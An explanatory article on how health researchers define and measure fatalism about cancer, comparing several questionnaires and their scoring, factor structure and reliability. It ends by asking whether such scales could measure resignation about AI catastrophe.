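# Fatalism scales from cancer and health research, and whether they can measure resignation about AI catastrophe

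## What do health researchers mean by fatalism?

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome is fixed in advance, or that no available action can change it. Health psychologists and nursing researchers have measured fatalistic beliefs since the 1990s, most often about cancer, because they suspected these beliefs lead people to skip tests and treatments that could save their lives. Some people who expect artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe talk about it in similar terms, so the cancer research may offer ways to study them.

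Lasser, Ayanian and colleagues (2008) describe a typical case in *Barriers to colorectal cancer screening in community health centers*, which asked patients near Boston why they had not been tested for bowel cancer. One man answered that if you had it you had it, but "they can't do anything to cure me". Screening (testing people without symptoms to find disease early) does work for this cancer, and his clinic had repeatedly scheduled a colonoscopy for him. His doctor blamed the missed appointments on his wife's death and his history of substance use, and had little idea what he thought about cancer. Three of the 16 unscreened patients gave fatalistic reasons, and none of their doctors knew about them. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is.

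In *Attitudes towards lung cancer screening in socioeconomically deprived and heavy smoking communities*, Quaife, Marlow and colleagues (2016) asked 21 smokers and ex-smokers in London to imagine being invited for a lung scan. One 63-year-old man said, "I think it's too late anyway," because he thought the damage was already done. Most of the people interviewed said they would go.

The nursing researcher Barbara Powe (2003), in *Cancer fatalism*, defined the attitude as "the belief that death is inevitable when cancer is present". Her definition fits both men, but it applies only once someone has the disease. Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones (2014), in *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish*, took a broader definition from Merriam-Webster, in which events are "fixed in advance so that human beings are powerless to change them". This covers the whole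 of life and leaves open whether the fixed events are good or bad. Someone who skips sunscreen because she believes she is destined never to get cancer is a fatalist under this definition, but that belief wouldn't make her one under Powe's.

Simon Blackburn gives a well-known fatalist argument in his *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, in an entry that appears in the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019). Either a bullet has my number on it, in which case precautions won't save me, or it doesn't, in which case I don't need them, so precautions are pointless. The argument fails because taking cover may determine whether the bullet hits. Half of it does hold for a cancer test, since getting tested today doesn't affect whether a tumor is growing today. But the test can change what happens next, so the Boston patient's reasoning is sound only if he is right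 that doctors can't cure him.

Fatalism is also different from determinism, the view that everything that happens has prior causes. According to *The psychology of fate*, a fatalist expects the same outcome regardless of what anyone does, while a determinist claims only that outcomes depend on causes. A determinist can consistently believe that smoking gave him cancer and that quitting would have spared him.

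### Getting cancer and dying of it

Another of the Boston patients, whose father had died of bowel cancer, figured that "if it's going to be there it's going to be there". His answer resembles the other man's, but it is about getting cancer, not about whether doctors can treat it. *Fatalism and Cancer*, a 2022 review chapter, calls the belief about getting the disease occurrence fatalism and the belief about dying of it outcome fatalism.

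The two beliefs affect different decisions. If cancer strikes whoever is meant to get it, there is no point in giving up cigarettes, and if it always kills, there is no point in finding it early or having chemotherapy. Occurrence fatalism alone is no reason to avoid screening, since a woman who is certain she will get breast cancer has more reason than most to look for it, as long as she thinks treatment works. People don't always reason this way. Health workers interviewed for *Perspectives of Aboriginal women on participation in mammographic screening* described women with a family history of cancer who avoided mammograms because "they think they're going to get it anyway". The belief that breast cancer is a death sentence also appears in the interviews, and the two beliefs together would make the avoidance understandable.

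Vrinten, Wardle and Marlow (2016), in *Cancer fear and fatalism among ethnic minority women in the United Kingdom*, asked women from six ethnic groups in England whether they agreed with two statements. One was that someone meant to get cancer "will get it no matter what they do", and the other was "If someone has cancer, it is already too late to get treated". The correlation between the answers was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so a woman's answer to one statement was a poor guide to her answer to the other. The study also measured general fatalism, the belief that fate decides the events of life. Among the 561 women from ethnic minorities, 56% of those who scored high on general fatalism thought that cancer was predetermined, against 19% of the rest. General fatalism had no clear link with thinking it was too late for treatment, but this second result is less secure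 because many women were unsure about the treatment statement (41% of the Pakistani women, for example) and the main analysis counted "not sure" as disagreement.

Other groups show the same split. *Fatalism and Cancer* describes a small study of 26 African American breast cancer survivors, many of whom put their illness down to fate. None of them agreed that it is already too late to treat someone who has breast cancer. In a US survey of 2,657 adults from 2013, which *Cancer Fatalism, Literacy, and Cancer Information Seeking in the American Public* covers, 58% agreed that they automatically think of death when they think of cancer, yet 71% rejected the idea that there is not much you can do to lower your chances of getting it. (Thinking of death is of course not the same as believing that death is certain.)

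Many researchers still use one name for both. *How supernatural and scientific beliefs influence individual cancer prevention behaviors* (2025) defines cancer fatalism as including powerlessness "in preventing or surviving cancer". *Beliefs about the effects of health behaviors on cancer risk* lists a broader set of fatalistic beliefs, including confusion about prevention advice, which a person could feel without being fatalistic.

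### Beliefs that resemble fatalism

Several ideas from psychology overlap with fatalism, and researchers have often measured one in place of another. The example sentences below are all about cancer, to make the differences easier to see.

| Term | What the person believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | The outcome is fixed, or no available action can change it | "If I'm meant to get it, I'll get it whatever I do." |
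| External locus of control | Other people or outside forces decide the outcome | "Whether I get better is up to my doctor." |
| Helplessness | My own efforts make no difference | "Nothing I try ever changes anything." |
| Pessimism | The outcome will be bad | "I expect the test will bring bad news." |
| Low self-efficacy | I am not able to carry out the action | "I know I should quit smoking, but I can't." |
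| Low response efficacy | The recommended action doesn't work | "I could take the test, but finding it early wouldn't help." |

Researchers most often confuse fatalism with external locus of control, which can have the opposite effect. Most of the Haitian patients in the Boston interviews told Lasser and colleagues that they would have the test if their doctor recommended it. "After God, it's doctors," one man explained. He placed control over his health outside himself, but much of it with doctors, who would send him for a colonoscopy. Esparza and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between fatalism and a sense of internal control among students in Texas. A low score on personal control is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of fatalism.

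Helplessness is closer to fatalism, with a correlation of 0.41 in the same study, but it was more strongly linked to symptoms of depression (0.40, compared with 0.20 for fatalism). The participants were mostly Hispanic undergraduates with an average age of 20, and the figures could differ among people old enough for cancer screening. The distinction still makes sense, because someone can feel in control of her job and family and also believe that the time of her death is already fixed.

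A pessimist may get tested because he expects bad news. One London smoker told Quaife and colleagues that she had tried to quit with her doctor's advice and couldn't, and that she wished she could. She doubted her ability to quit (low self-efficacy), but said nothing to suggest that quitting was useless.

Low response efficacy is the hardest to separate from fatalism about dying. The Boston patient who thought that doctors couldn't cure him doubted that treatment works, and his fatalism consists mostly of that doubt. But response efficacy is narrower than fatalism, because it concerns one particular action. A woman who thinks chemotherapy is useless but would agree to surgery has low response efficacy for chemotherapy, and she would be a fatalist if she thought that no available treatment would help.

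### Structural and cosmological fatalism

The sociologist Gabriel Acevedo proposed two sources of the sense of powerlessness in his 2005 dissertation, which Esparza and colleagues summarize. Structural fatalism is powerlessness that comes from a person's social position. It arises when rules and circumstances tightly control people's lives and they have neither a say nor a way out, as under slavery or in deep poverty. Cosmological fatalism, which the same person can also hold, is giving up control to God, fate or some other higher power, often willingly.

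Two women who have never had a mammogram might both say that cancer is out of their hands. One has no insurance and has watched her neighbors die of cancers found late. The other believes that God has already set the length of her life. A pamphlet about survival rates doesn't address either woman's reason. Free treatment would address only the first woman's, and she may also be right about her prospects.

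The two kinds can vary independently. *Fatalism in Post-Revolution Egypt* (2014) found that social and theological fatalism were unrelated among 136 adults interviewed after the presidential election of June 2012. In earlier survey data, the two were correlated in most countries, though not in Egypt. In *Social Forces*, Acevedo compared Muslims and Christians living in the same Muslim-majority countries. The Christians were no more fatalistic than the Muslims, except in Indonesia, where they were more so. However, Muslims reported a stronger belief that cosmological forces control life's outcomes.

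Belief in God's control doesn't always lead to passivity, either. *Fatalism and Cancer* includes interviews with Arab women in Israel, some of whom saw cancer as a test from God and also believed that God leaves the outcome up to the patient. In the terms used above, they were fatalistic about getting cancer but not about dying of it.

### How researchers measure a belief

An item is a question or statement on a questionnaire, such as "I have learned that what is going to happen will happen". A scale is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into one score. The best-known scale in this field is the Powe Fatalism Inventory, which has 15 yes-or-no items about cancer. Researchers use several items because random errors, such as a respondent misreading a word, affect a combined score less than a single answer.

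Reliability is how consistent the scores are. One check is to give people the same scale twice. When Esparza and colleagues did this a week apart with their six fatalism items, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.71. Another check is whether the items agree with each other, which researchers usually express as Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally falls between 0 and 1. For items with similar variances, alpha is roughly

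α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. The six items had an alpha of 0.76, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35. The formula also shows what would have happened if Vrinten and colleagues had added their two statements together. With k = 2 and r = 0.19, alpha comes to about 0.32, far below the 0.7 that researchers commonly ask for. They sensibly analyzed the statements separately.

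Validity is how far a scale measures what its makers say it measures. A scale can be reliable without being valid, since answers to six items about luck might agree closely and still have little to do with fatalism. To check validity, researchers compare a scale with other measures that it should, or should not, resemble. The luck items that Esparza and colleagues wrote correlated at 0.60 with an established measure of belief in good luck and at only 0.05 with depression, which is the pattern a valid scale should show. They couldn't compare their fatalism items with a similar measure, because they knew of no existing measure of that belief alone.

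Small changes in the wording of a survey item can greatly change how fatalistic smokers appear. In the survey by Quaife and colleagues, 48% of current smokers agreed that a lung cancer diagnosis is a death sentence, compared with 13% of ex-smokers. But 41% of smokers and 51% of ex-smokers agreed that lung cancer can often be cured, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

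Factor analysis is a statistical method for grouping related items. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of items, then looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the pattern. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the two are related. Esparza and colleagues gave 90 items to 400 students and found five factors. "Everything that happens is part of God's plan" had a loading of 0.88 on one factor and much lower loadings on the rest. An item about bad things being meant to happen was less clear-cut, with loadings of 0.58 on the factor they called fatalism and 0.47 on the one they called divine control. The calculation only groups the items, so researchers have to read them, decide what they have in common, and name the factors themselves.

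### Resignation about AI catastrophe

Someone could adapt the Boston patients' sentences to AI: if they're going to build it, they're going to build it, and nobody will be able to stop what comes after. An AI catastrophe here means AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. Resignation about AI catastrophe means expecting one and believing that no available action would make it less likely.

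Both parts of that definition are needed. Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if things go on as they are. One thinks a treaty between governments would lower it to 20%, and the other thinks it would stay at 60% whatever anyone did. Only the second person is resigned. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks nothing could change it isn't resigned either, since she doesn't expect a catastrophe.

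Indifference is also different, because it concerns how much a person cares, but it can look just like resignation from the outside. One of the unscreened women in the Boston study told the interviewer that she had "the world's best digestive system". She skipped the same test as the man who thought he was beyond cure, and nobody could tell the two apart from a record of missed appointments. Likewise, a person who never writes to a politician about AI may have given up, or may never have thought about the subject.

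AI raises a question that cancer does not, which is who would have to act. A patient can book her own colonoscopy, but hardly anyone can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, and a person who says so is probably right. She is resigned only if she also lacks collective efficacy, the belief that a group such as a public or a set of governments can act together and succeed. A person who feels powerless herself but thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe is not resigned.

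## What do the main scales ask, and how are they scored?

Cohn and Esparza del Villar (2015), in *Fatalism and Health Behavior*, put the number of existing fatalism scales at more than 50, and the 46 studies in their review used 23 different ones. Five of the better-known scales differ a good deal in subject, length and scoring.

| Instrument | Subject | Items | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
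| Powe Fatalism Inventory (1995) | Cancer | 15 | Yes or no | One point per yes, from 0 to 15 |
| HINTS items (survey began in 2003) | Cancer | Usually 2 to 5, depending on the study | Four or five options, from strongly agree to strongly disagree | No standard method |
| Shen, Condit and Wright scale (2009) | Health | 20 | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Three parts, which add up to between 20 and 100 |
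| Multidimensional Fatalism Measure (2014) | Life in general | 30 | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) | Five separate scores, each from 6 to 30 |
| Religious Health Fatalism Questionnaire (2008) | Health and God | 17 | Five options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree | Three parts, with 11, 4 and 2 items |

### The Powe Fatalism Inventory

Barbara Powe published her inventory in 1995, in a study of which older people completed a test kit for bowel cancer. The 192 participants had an average age of 76. According to Esparza and colleagues, the inventory was the most used fatalism scale by 2014.

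One of Powe's items is "I believe if someone gets cancer, it was meant to be", and another is that people who get cancer are close to death. Each yes adds one point, according to *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer*, and a higher total means more fatalism. Powe divided the items into four parts: fear, pessimism, predetermination (the belief that whoever is meant to get cancer will get it) and the inevitability of death.

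In *Factor structure and internal reliability of cultural belief scales about colorectal cancer*, Lee (2018) adapted the inventory for bowel cancer screening in South Korea and listed the 15 items that make up the score. Seven are versions of one idea, that people who are meant to get bowel cancer will get it whatever they eat or do and whatever doctors and nurses tell them. Five are about dying of the disease, for instance that it will kill the respondent "no matter when it is found and how it is treated". One combines destiny with death, and the last two are about fear.

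This distribution fits poorly with Powe's definition of cancer fatalism, which is only about dying of the disease. A man who thinks that smoking causes cancer and that cancer always kills fits her definition but would score about 5. A woman who thinks that cancer strikes whoever is meant to get it, but that doctors can usually cure it, would score higher, at about 7, even though she doesn't fit the definition.

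The two fear items are also odd because they are about people in general and are obviously true of some people. One is that getting checked "makes people scared that they may really have colorectal cancer", and the other is that some people would rather not know whether they have it. A nurse who has watched patients cancel their colonoscopies could answer yes to both and gain two points, whatever she believed about fate.

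Researchers have also changed the inventory a great deal. Lee replaced the yes-or-no answers with five levels of agreement. Rachel Mayo cut the list to 11 yes-or-no items: five on predetermination, three on pessimism, two on inevitable death and one on religion, with no separate part for fear. *Factors associated with breast cancer screening intention in Kathmandu Valley, Nepal* used her version, as did *Multilevel factors associated with clinical breast examination uptake among women* (Afaya, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey in northern Ghana. A score of 6 means answering yes to more than half of Mayo's items but only 40% of Powe's, so readers have to check which version each study used before comparing their averages.

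### The HINTS items

The Health Information National Trends Survey is a US government survey about how people find and use health information. Its latest questionnaire, HINTS 8, includes four statements that researchers often use to measure cancer fatalism:

- Cancer seems to come from just about everything.
- "There's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer."
- So many recommendations exist for preventing cancer that a person can't easily tell which to follow.
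- "When I think about cancer, I automatically think about death."

The second statement appears 13 times in HINTS's record of past questionnaires, always with the same wording, which makes it useful for tracking opinion over the years. The statement about death was added later.

Only the second statement is plainly fatalistic, and it covers getting cancer but not dying of it. Reading a lot of health news could convince someone that almost everything causes cancer, and she could then avoid as many of those things as she can. Finding the advice confusing isn't plainly fatalistic either, since a person has to believe that prevention is possible to worry about which advice to follow. Cohn and Esparza del Villar describe the first three statements, which Jeff Niederdeppe and Andrea Levy used as a set in 2007, as measures of pessimism, helplessness and confusion.

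Nobody designed these HINTS survey statements as a scale, so each research team decides which to use and whether to combine them. *Beliefs associated with cancer screening behaviors*, a study of African American adults and African immigrants, used two statements, one about lowering your chances of getting cancer and one about thinking of death. *Examining the Role of Information Behavior in Linking Cancer Risk Perception*, a survey in China, added "everything causes cancer" and averaged the three. *The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs*, a Florida study, kept the statements separate, which is safer because they have so little in common.

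The longest version comes from *Beliefs and Information Seeking in Patients With Cancer in Southwest China*, which averaged five items into a "fatalism scale". The fifth was "In adults, cancer is more common than heart disease." That is a question of fact and doesn't measure belief in fate. The study used five items instead of the usual three because they gave a higher Cronbach's alpha, but alpha tends to rise as a scale gets longer, and a high alpha can't show that a particular item measures fatalism.

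Researchers don't agree on which answers are fatalistic. *Cancer beliefs and screening behaviors* classed "I'd rather not know my chances of getting cancer" as a non-fatalistic belief, but Powe's inventory adds a point to the fatalism score for agreeing that some people don't want to know if they have cancer.

The numbering of the answers can also mislead. Studies often code them from 1 for strongly agree to 4 for strongly disagree, so the most fatalistic respondent gets the lowest total unless the researchers reverse the numbers. Zaidi, Gazarian and colleagues (2023) combined all four statements in *Examining the Impact of Selected Sociodemographic Factors and Cancer-Related Fatalistic Beliefs*, a study of how Americans aged 65 and over use health technology. They give the usual coding and treat a higher score as more fatalistic, but their description of the measure doesn't mention reversing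 the numbers. If they didn't, their finding that more fatalistic people use less of this technology would actually mean that they use more.

### The Shen, Condit and Wright scale

Shen, Condit and Wright based their 2009 scale on Powe's inventory but widened it from cancer to health in general. They kept the parts on predetermination and pessimism and added one on luck, with items such as "I will get diseases if I am unlucky". *Fatālisma skala*, a description of the scale from Rīgas Stradiņa universitāte in Latvia, gives ten items on predetermination, four on luck and six on pessimism. It also reports that the scale's developers considered it better suited than earlier ones to research in different cultures. The university has Latvian and Russian versions from 2016.

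Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. The middle option suits people who are unsure better than a yes-or-no choice, but it makes the total harder to interpret. A woman who gives 5 to all ten predetermination items and 1 to everything else scores 60, as does a man who answers 3 to every item because he has never thought about the subject. Separate scores for the three parts would show the difference (50, 4 and 6 for her; 30, 12 and 18 for him).

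### The Multidimensional Fatalism Measure

Esparza and colleagues wanted a measure that worked equally well in English and Spanish. Translating a finished scale often carries over idioms and assumptions from the first language, so they had two bilingual experts write the items in both languages at once. They also preferred broad statements to ones tied to a single topic. For example, they rejected an item saying that it doesn't matter who is in political power because God decides what happens in a country.

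The final 30 items form five parts of six items each:

| Part | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Fatalism | "There is no sense in planning a lot" |
| Helplessness | "No matter how hard I try, I still cannot succeed in life." |
| Luck | "Some people are simply born being lucky." |
| Divine control | "God controls everything good and bad that happens to a person." |
| Internality (a sense of personal control) | "What happens to me in the future mostly depends on me." |

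None of the items mention illness, so the measure is easy to use for any subject. But a person can believe that most of life follows a fixed course and still make an exception for cancer, or believe that cancer is fated when most of life is not.

The researcher adds up the six answers in each part separately. A single total for all 30 would make little sense, because a high internality score means a strong sense of personal control, which is close to the opposite of fatalism. Agreeing with one of the luck items, "Luck does not exist", indicates less belief in luck, so its answers need reversing before they are added.

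Researchers have not settled how high a score must be to count as fatalistic. *Evaluating Fatalism Among Breast Cancer Survivors in a Heterogeneous Hispanic Population* found no recommended cut-off points and chose its own, with 6 to 12 as low, 12 to 21 as moderate and 21 to 30 as high, so the ranges overlap at 12 and 21. Other researchers set the cut-off from their own sample. Vrinten and colleagues measured general fatalism on a separate four-item scale that runs from 0 to 16, and they called a woman highly fatalistic if she scored 9 or more, because 9 was the median in their survey. A woman who scored 9 might have counted as low in a survey of more fatalistic people.

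### The Religious Health Fatalism Questionnaire

*Development and validation of a religious health fatalism measure* (2008) introduced a questionnaire for African American churchgoers. Its items came from focus groups and interviews with members of several denominations, including Baptists, Methodists and Catholics. The study tested the items on 276 people, most from Black churches in Nashville.

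Divine Provision has 11 items about God providing good health, for example in answer to prayer. The four Destined Plan items are about illness as part of a plan that God has made. The two Helpless Inevitability items are about having little control over one's health and about personal action mattering less because the outcome is inevitable. This third part is the closest to fatalism in the ordinary sense, but it has only two of the 17 items, so the total score depends mostly on trust in God.

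People with that trust can either avoid or seek medical care. One Divine Provision item is that a person with enough faith will heal "without doctors having to do anything", and somebody who agrees with it might well not see a doctor. Another is that the respondent prays for God's will to be done when she has a health problem, which she could do while also seeing a doctor.

Nageeb, Vu and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting a religious health fatalism measure for use in Muslim populations*, encountered this difference when they discussed the items with 50 Muslim women in Chicago. They had already dropped six items that conflicted with Muslim doctrine, and all of Helpless Inevitability, which had performed poorly in the original study. The women objected to several of the remaining items because they saw no conflict between trusting God and looking after themselves. For instance, they disagreed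 with an item about not worrying about their health because it is in Allah's hands, which the team changed to "I trust in Allah to provide good health." The team also changed an item about having to wait for Allah's time to be healed to one about Allah controlling when the respondent returns to good health.

The new wording is fairer to the women's beliefs, but it leaves out the passivity that made the old items fatalistic. When 58 women from two mosques later answered the nine revised items, they scored 32.5 out of 36 on average. They had come to a health education program, which suggests they had not given up on their health. The revised questionnaire probably measures religious trust more than fatalism, and with scores so close to the maximum, it can't distinguish well between respondents.

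*Development and validation of the Fatalistic Causal Attributions of Cancer Questionnaire* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Greenblatt-Kimron, 2021) presents a newer instrument that measures the reasons behind fatalistic beliefs. Its 18 items cover divine providence, chance or luck, unavoidable environmental or genetic causes, and personal resilience as a protection against cancer. Two people who both think they can't avoid cancer might answer very differently if one attributes it to God and the other to her genes. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the questionnaire alongside a scale that measures how strong a person's fatalism is.

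### Short forms and single questions

Few surveys have room for all 15 questions in Powe's inventory. Vrinten and colleagues used two, one about getting cancer and one about its being too late for treatment, in a wider study of cancer attitudes and cervical screening. Interviewers visited women at home with a questionnaire available in seven languages. The study replaced yes and no with five levels of agreement, then converted the answers back to yes and no for the analysis. The two items cover both of the main beliefs that people call cancer fatalism and leave out the inventory's fear items, but they measure each belief with only one question.

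A short form can also result from statistical testing. *Fatalism Revisited* (2015) tested a modified Powe inventory on African American women with breast cancer and found that only five items, about predetermination and God's will, measured fatalism well. It notes that these five don't cover everything that defines fatalism. A researcher who used them would learn little about whether the women expected to die of their cancer.

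Some studies measure fatalism with a single question, and Cohn and Esparza del Villar list several. One study of children's teeth used "Most children eventually develop dental cavities." A parent could agree with that simply because she knows the statistics, and she might brush her child's teeth twice a day for that reason.

Other single questions mention the behavior that the researcher wants to explain. One cancer screening study used "If I have cancer, it can't be cured anyway, so why bother to check." A study of seat belts used "There is no point in using seat belts since you can't change your destiny." People who wear seat belts will reject the second statement, since agreeing would mean admitting that they do something pointless every day. Answers would therefore correlate with seat belt use even if belief in destiny had no effect on whether people wear them. A better version would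 ask about destiny and seat belts separately.

### One woman, three instruments

Teresa, an invented respondent, is 58. She believes that every illness is part of God's plan, but also that God expects people to look after themselves and usually heals them through doctors. She trusts cancer treatment because she saw it save her sister. She eats carefully, but health news confuses her and she has stopped trying to follow it.

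On Powe's inventory, she agrees that if someone gets cancer it was meant to be, and that anyone meant to have it will have it. She says no to the statements that food, effort and medical advice make no difference, and to every statement that cancer ends in death. She says yes to both fear items, thinking of a neighbor who refuses to see a doctor. Her total is 4 out of 15, including two points for the answers she based on her neighbor.

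Suppose the HINTS statements are scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Teresa somewhat agrees that everything seems to cause cancer (3) and strongly agrees that there are too many recommendations (4). She somewhat disagrees that there's not much you can do (2) and strongly disagrees that cancer makes her think of death (1). Her average depends on which of these statements a study includes.

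On the Multidimensional Fatalism Measure, she gives the six divine control items 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4. Her answers to the six fatalism items vary more. She gives 5 to bad things happening because they were meant to happen and 4 to "what is going to happen will happen", but only 1 each to there being no sense in planning and to being unable to change the future. She gives the other two items 2 each. She hardly ever feels helpless, and her answers to the helplessness items add up to 8.

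| Measure | Teresa's score | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powe Fatalism Inventory | 4 | 0 to 15 | 7.5 |
| HINTS: everything causes cancer, not much you can do, too many recommendations | 3.0 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| HINTS: all four statements | 2.5 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| HINTS: everything causes cancer, not much you can do, thinking of death | 2.0 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
| HINTS: not much you can do, thinking of death | 1.5 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 |
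| Multidimensional Fatalism Measure: divine control | 28 | 6 to 30 | 18 |
| Multidimensional Fatalism Measure: fatalism | 15 | 6 to 30 | 18 |
| Multidimensional Fatalism Measure: helplessness | 8 | 6 to 30 | 18 |

If the cutoff is the midpoint (arbitrary, but no more so than a sample's median), Teresa counts as a fatalist on the first set of HINTS statements and on divine control, but not on Powe's inventory, the two shorter HINTS sets that include death, or the fatalism part of the Multidimensional Fatalism Measure. Her HINTS average falls from 3.0 to 2.0 when a study replaces the statement about recommendations with the one about death, even though her four answers stay the same.

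The low scores describe Teresa better. She thinks that diet can lower her risk and that treatment works, so she believes her actions can make a difference. Her high HINTS score comes mainly from confusion, which clearer health advice might fix. Her divine control score accurately reflects her faith, but a woman who held the same beliefs about God's plan and refused to see a doctor would score just as high.

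## Do the scales measure one belief, and how reliably?

Teresa counts as a fatalist on some measures and not on others. This would matter little if they were all rough measures of the same belief. For his 2005 master's thesis, which Esparza and colleagues summarize, Oscar Esparza tested whether they are. He found 51 scales used to measure fatalism, took 239 items from 29 of the most common, and ran a factor analysis to see which answers went together.

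The items fell into five groups. One was about events being fixed in advance, and he called it fatalism. He named the others helplessness, luck, divine control and internality, and he reversed the internality answers so that a high score meant a lack of personal control. The correlations between groups ran from 0.05 to 0.48:

| Pair of groups | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Helplessness and divine control | 0.05 |
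| Lack of personal control and divine control | 0.10 |
| Luck and divine control | 0.20 |
| Fatalism and lack of personal control | 0.27 |
| Fatalism and helplessness | 0.48 |

Even with a correlation of 0.48, differences in helplessness account for only about 23% of the variation in fatalism. With a correlation of 0.05, how helpless a woman feels does not predict whether she thinks God controls her life, yet researchers had used items about both to measure fatalism.

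Of the 239 items, 108 fitted none of the groups. One was "Whenever I don't feel well, I should consult a medically trained professional," which many fatalists and non-fatalists would agree with. Another, "I've had a good life, what's left is a bonus," sounds more like contentment. But an item can also fail to fit because it covers a narrow subject that few others mention.

The list of five factors isn't settled either. Cohn and Esparza del Villar describe what appears to be the same analysis of 239 items from 29 scales, but they list the factors as destiny, luck, pessimism, helplessness and externality. Their list omits divine control and makes pessimism a separate factor.

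Esparza and colleagues wrote new items for their own scale, keeping the original five groups, and tested them with confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the arrangement fits than assuming the items are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, adjusted for how complicated the arrangement is. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* gives the usual standards. CFI should be above 0.90, or above 0.95 on stricter advice, and an RMSEA below 0.08 is reasonable. Among 391 students who had not taken part in the first analysis, the five-factor arrangement had a CFI of 0.97 and an RMSEA of 0.04.

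Those are good figures, but the team had written the items to fit five factors and kept the six that best fitted each one. The factor they consider the core of fatalism was the weakest of the five in the first analysis, explaining 2.5% of the variation in answers to the 90 trial items, compared with 18% for divine control. The two factors correlated at 0.50, which is fairly high for beliefs that the team wants researchers to treat as separate. One of the plainest fatalism items, that if something bad is going to happen to the respondent it will happen "no matter what I do", had a loading of 0.37, so the factor explained only about 14% of the variation in answers to it.

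### The structure of Powe's inventory

Powe divided her 15 items into four parts, so a factor analysis should find four factors. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Powe Fatalism Inventory* (2024), Keller, Toriola and Schneider found two when they gave the inventory to 400 women aged 50 to 64 who had joined a study of breast density. Six items formed a factor on predetermination, and the other nine formed one on pessimism. Fear and the inevitability of death did not appear as separate factors.

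The result gives the inventory some support, because the two factors roughly match the beliefs about getting cancer and about dying of it, and every item had a loading of at least 0.59 on its own factor. Women who agreed with the two fear items therefore tended to agree with the other items on the same factor. This doesn't show that the fear items measure fatalism, since frightened people may just be more pessimistic.

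Keller and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.32 between the inventory and an eight-item scale of breast cancer fear, and they count this as evidence of the inventory's validity. The evidence is weak because an inventory that contains fear items should correlate with a fear scale whether or not its other items measure fatalism.

A better check is to compare the inventory with another fatalism scale. Nageeb and colleagues did this with an eight-item version of their religious questionnaire, which correlated at 0.52 with a modified Powe inventory. They had 53 respondents, so the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.7. Their questionnaire correlated almost as strongly (0.47) with a measure of seeing hardship as punishment from Allah, which they had included as a measure of a different concept.

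*Fatalism Revisited* rated the inventory less favorably than Keller and colleagues did, finding only five strong items, none of them about death being inevitable. The difference may be due to the samples. The women in *Fatalism Revisited* already had breast cancer, and a patient's answer about whether cancer always kills might depend on her own prognosis or her need for hope. Neither study tested this explanation.

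The 11-item version that Afaya and colleagues used in Ghana also has four parts, but factor analysis can't confirm the part on religion because that part has only one item.

### What a high alpha leaves open

Studies of fatalism usually give Cronbach's alpha as evidence that their scale is reliable. But alpha rises with the number of items, k, as well as with their average correlation, r. Rearranging the formula for alpha, as *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* does, gives the average correlation:

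r = α / (k − (k − 1)·α)

A reader can use this version and a published alpha to estimate how closely the items agree. The last column below gives that estimate, except for the two British items. For those, Vrinten and colleagues published the correlation, and the alpha is estimated from it.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powe inventory, predetermination factor (Keller and colleagues) | 6 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
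| Powe inventory, pessimism factor (Keller and colleagues) | 9 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Short Powe inventory (*Factors associated with breast cancer screening intention in Kathmandu Valley, Nepal*) | 11 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Short Powe inventory (Afaya and colleagues) | 11 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Full Powe inventory (*Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer*) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Shen, Condit and Wright scale | 20 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
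| Two Powe items (Vrinten and colleagues) | 2 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The full Powe inventory in *Beliefs, fear and awareness of women about breast cancer* has an alpha of 0.79, above the usual minimum of 0.7. But its items correlate with each other hardly more strongly than the two that Vrinten and colleagues considered too weakly related to combine. Fifteen items with the British average correlation of 0.19 would reach an alpha of 0.78, so most of the difference between 0.32 and 0.79 is due to the number of items.

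Alpha can be high even when a scale measures two unrelated things. Suppose seven of a scale's 15 items are about getting cancer and eight are about dying of it. Each item correlates at 0.5 with others on the same subject and not at all with the rest. Of the 105 pairs of items, 49 are on the same subject, so the average correlation is 0.5 × 49/105, or 0.23, and alpha is 0.82. A study could truthfully call this scale reliable, although a middling total might mean a strong belief that cancer is destined, a strong belief that it kills, or a mild version of both.

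*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that a scale's items must agree with each other if the scale measures one thing, but that their agreement doesn't prove it does. *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion* includes a simulation of long scales with several parts. Most had an alpha above 0.80, regardless of how closely the parts were related.

Alpha also rises when items repeat one another. People who agree with one of Powe's seven items on predetermination will probably agree with the next. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for items that overlap in meaning.

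The four-item scale of general fatalism that Vrinten and colleagues used had a low alpha, 0.61. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of the women would switch between the high and low groups if they were asked four different but equally good questions. Such random switching usually makes real differences look smaller, so the link between general fatalism and the belief that cancer is predetermined may be stronger than it appeared in the survey.

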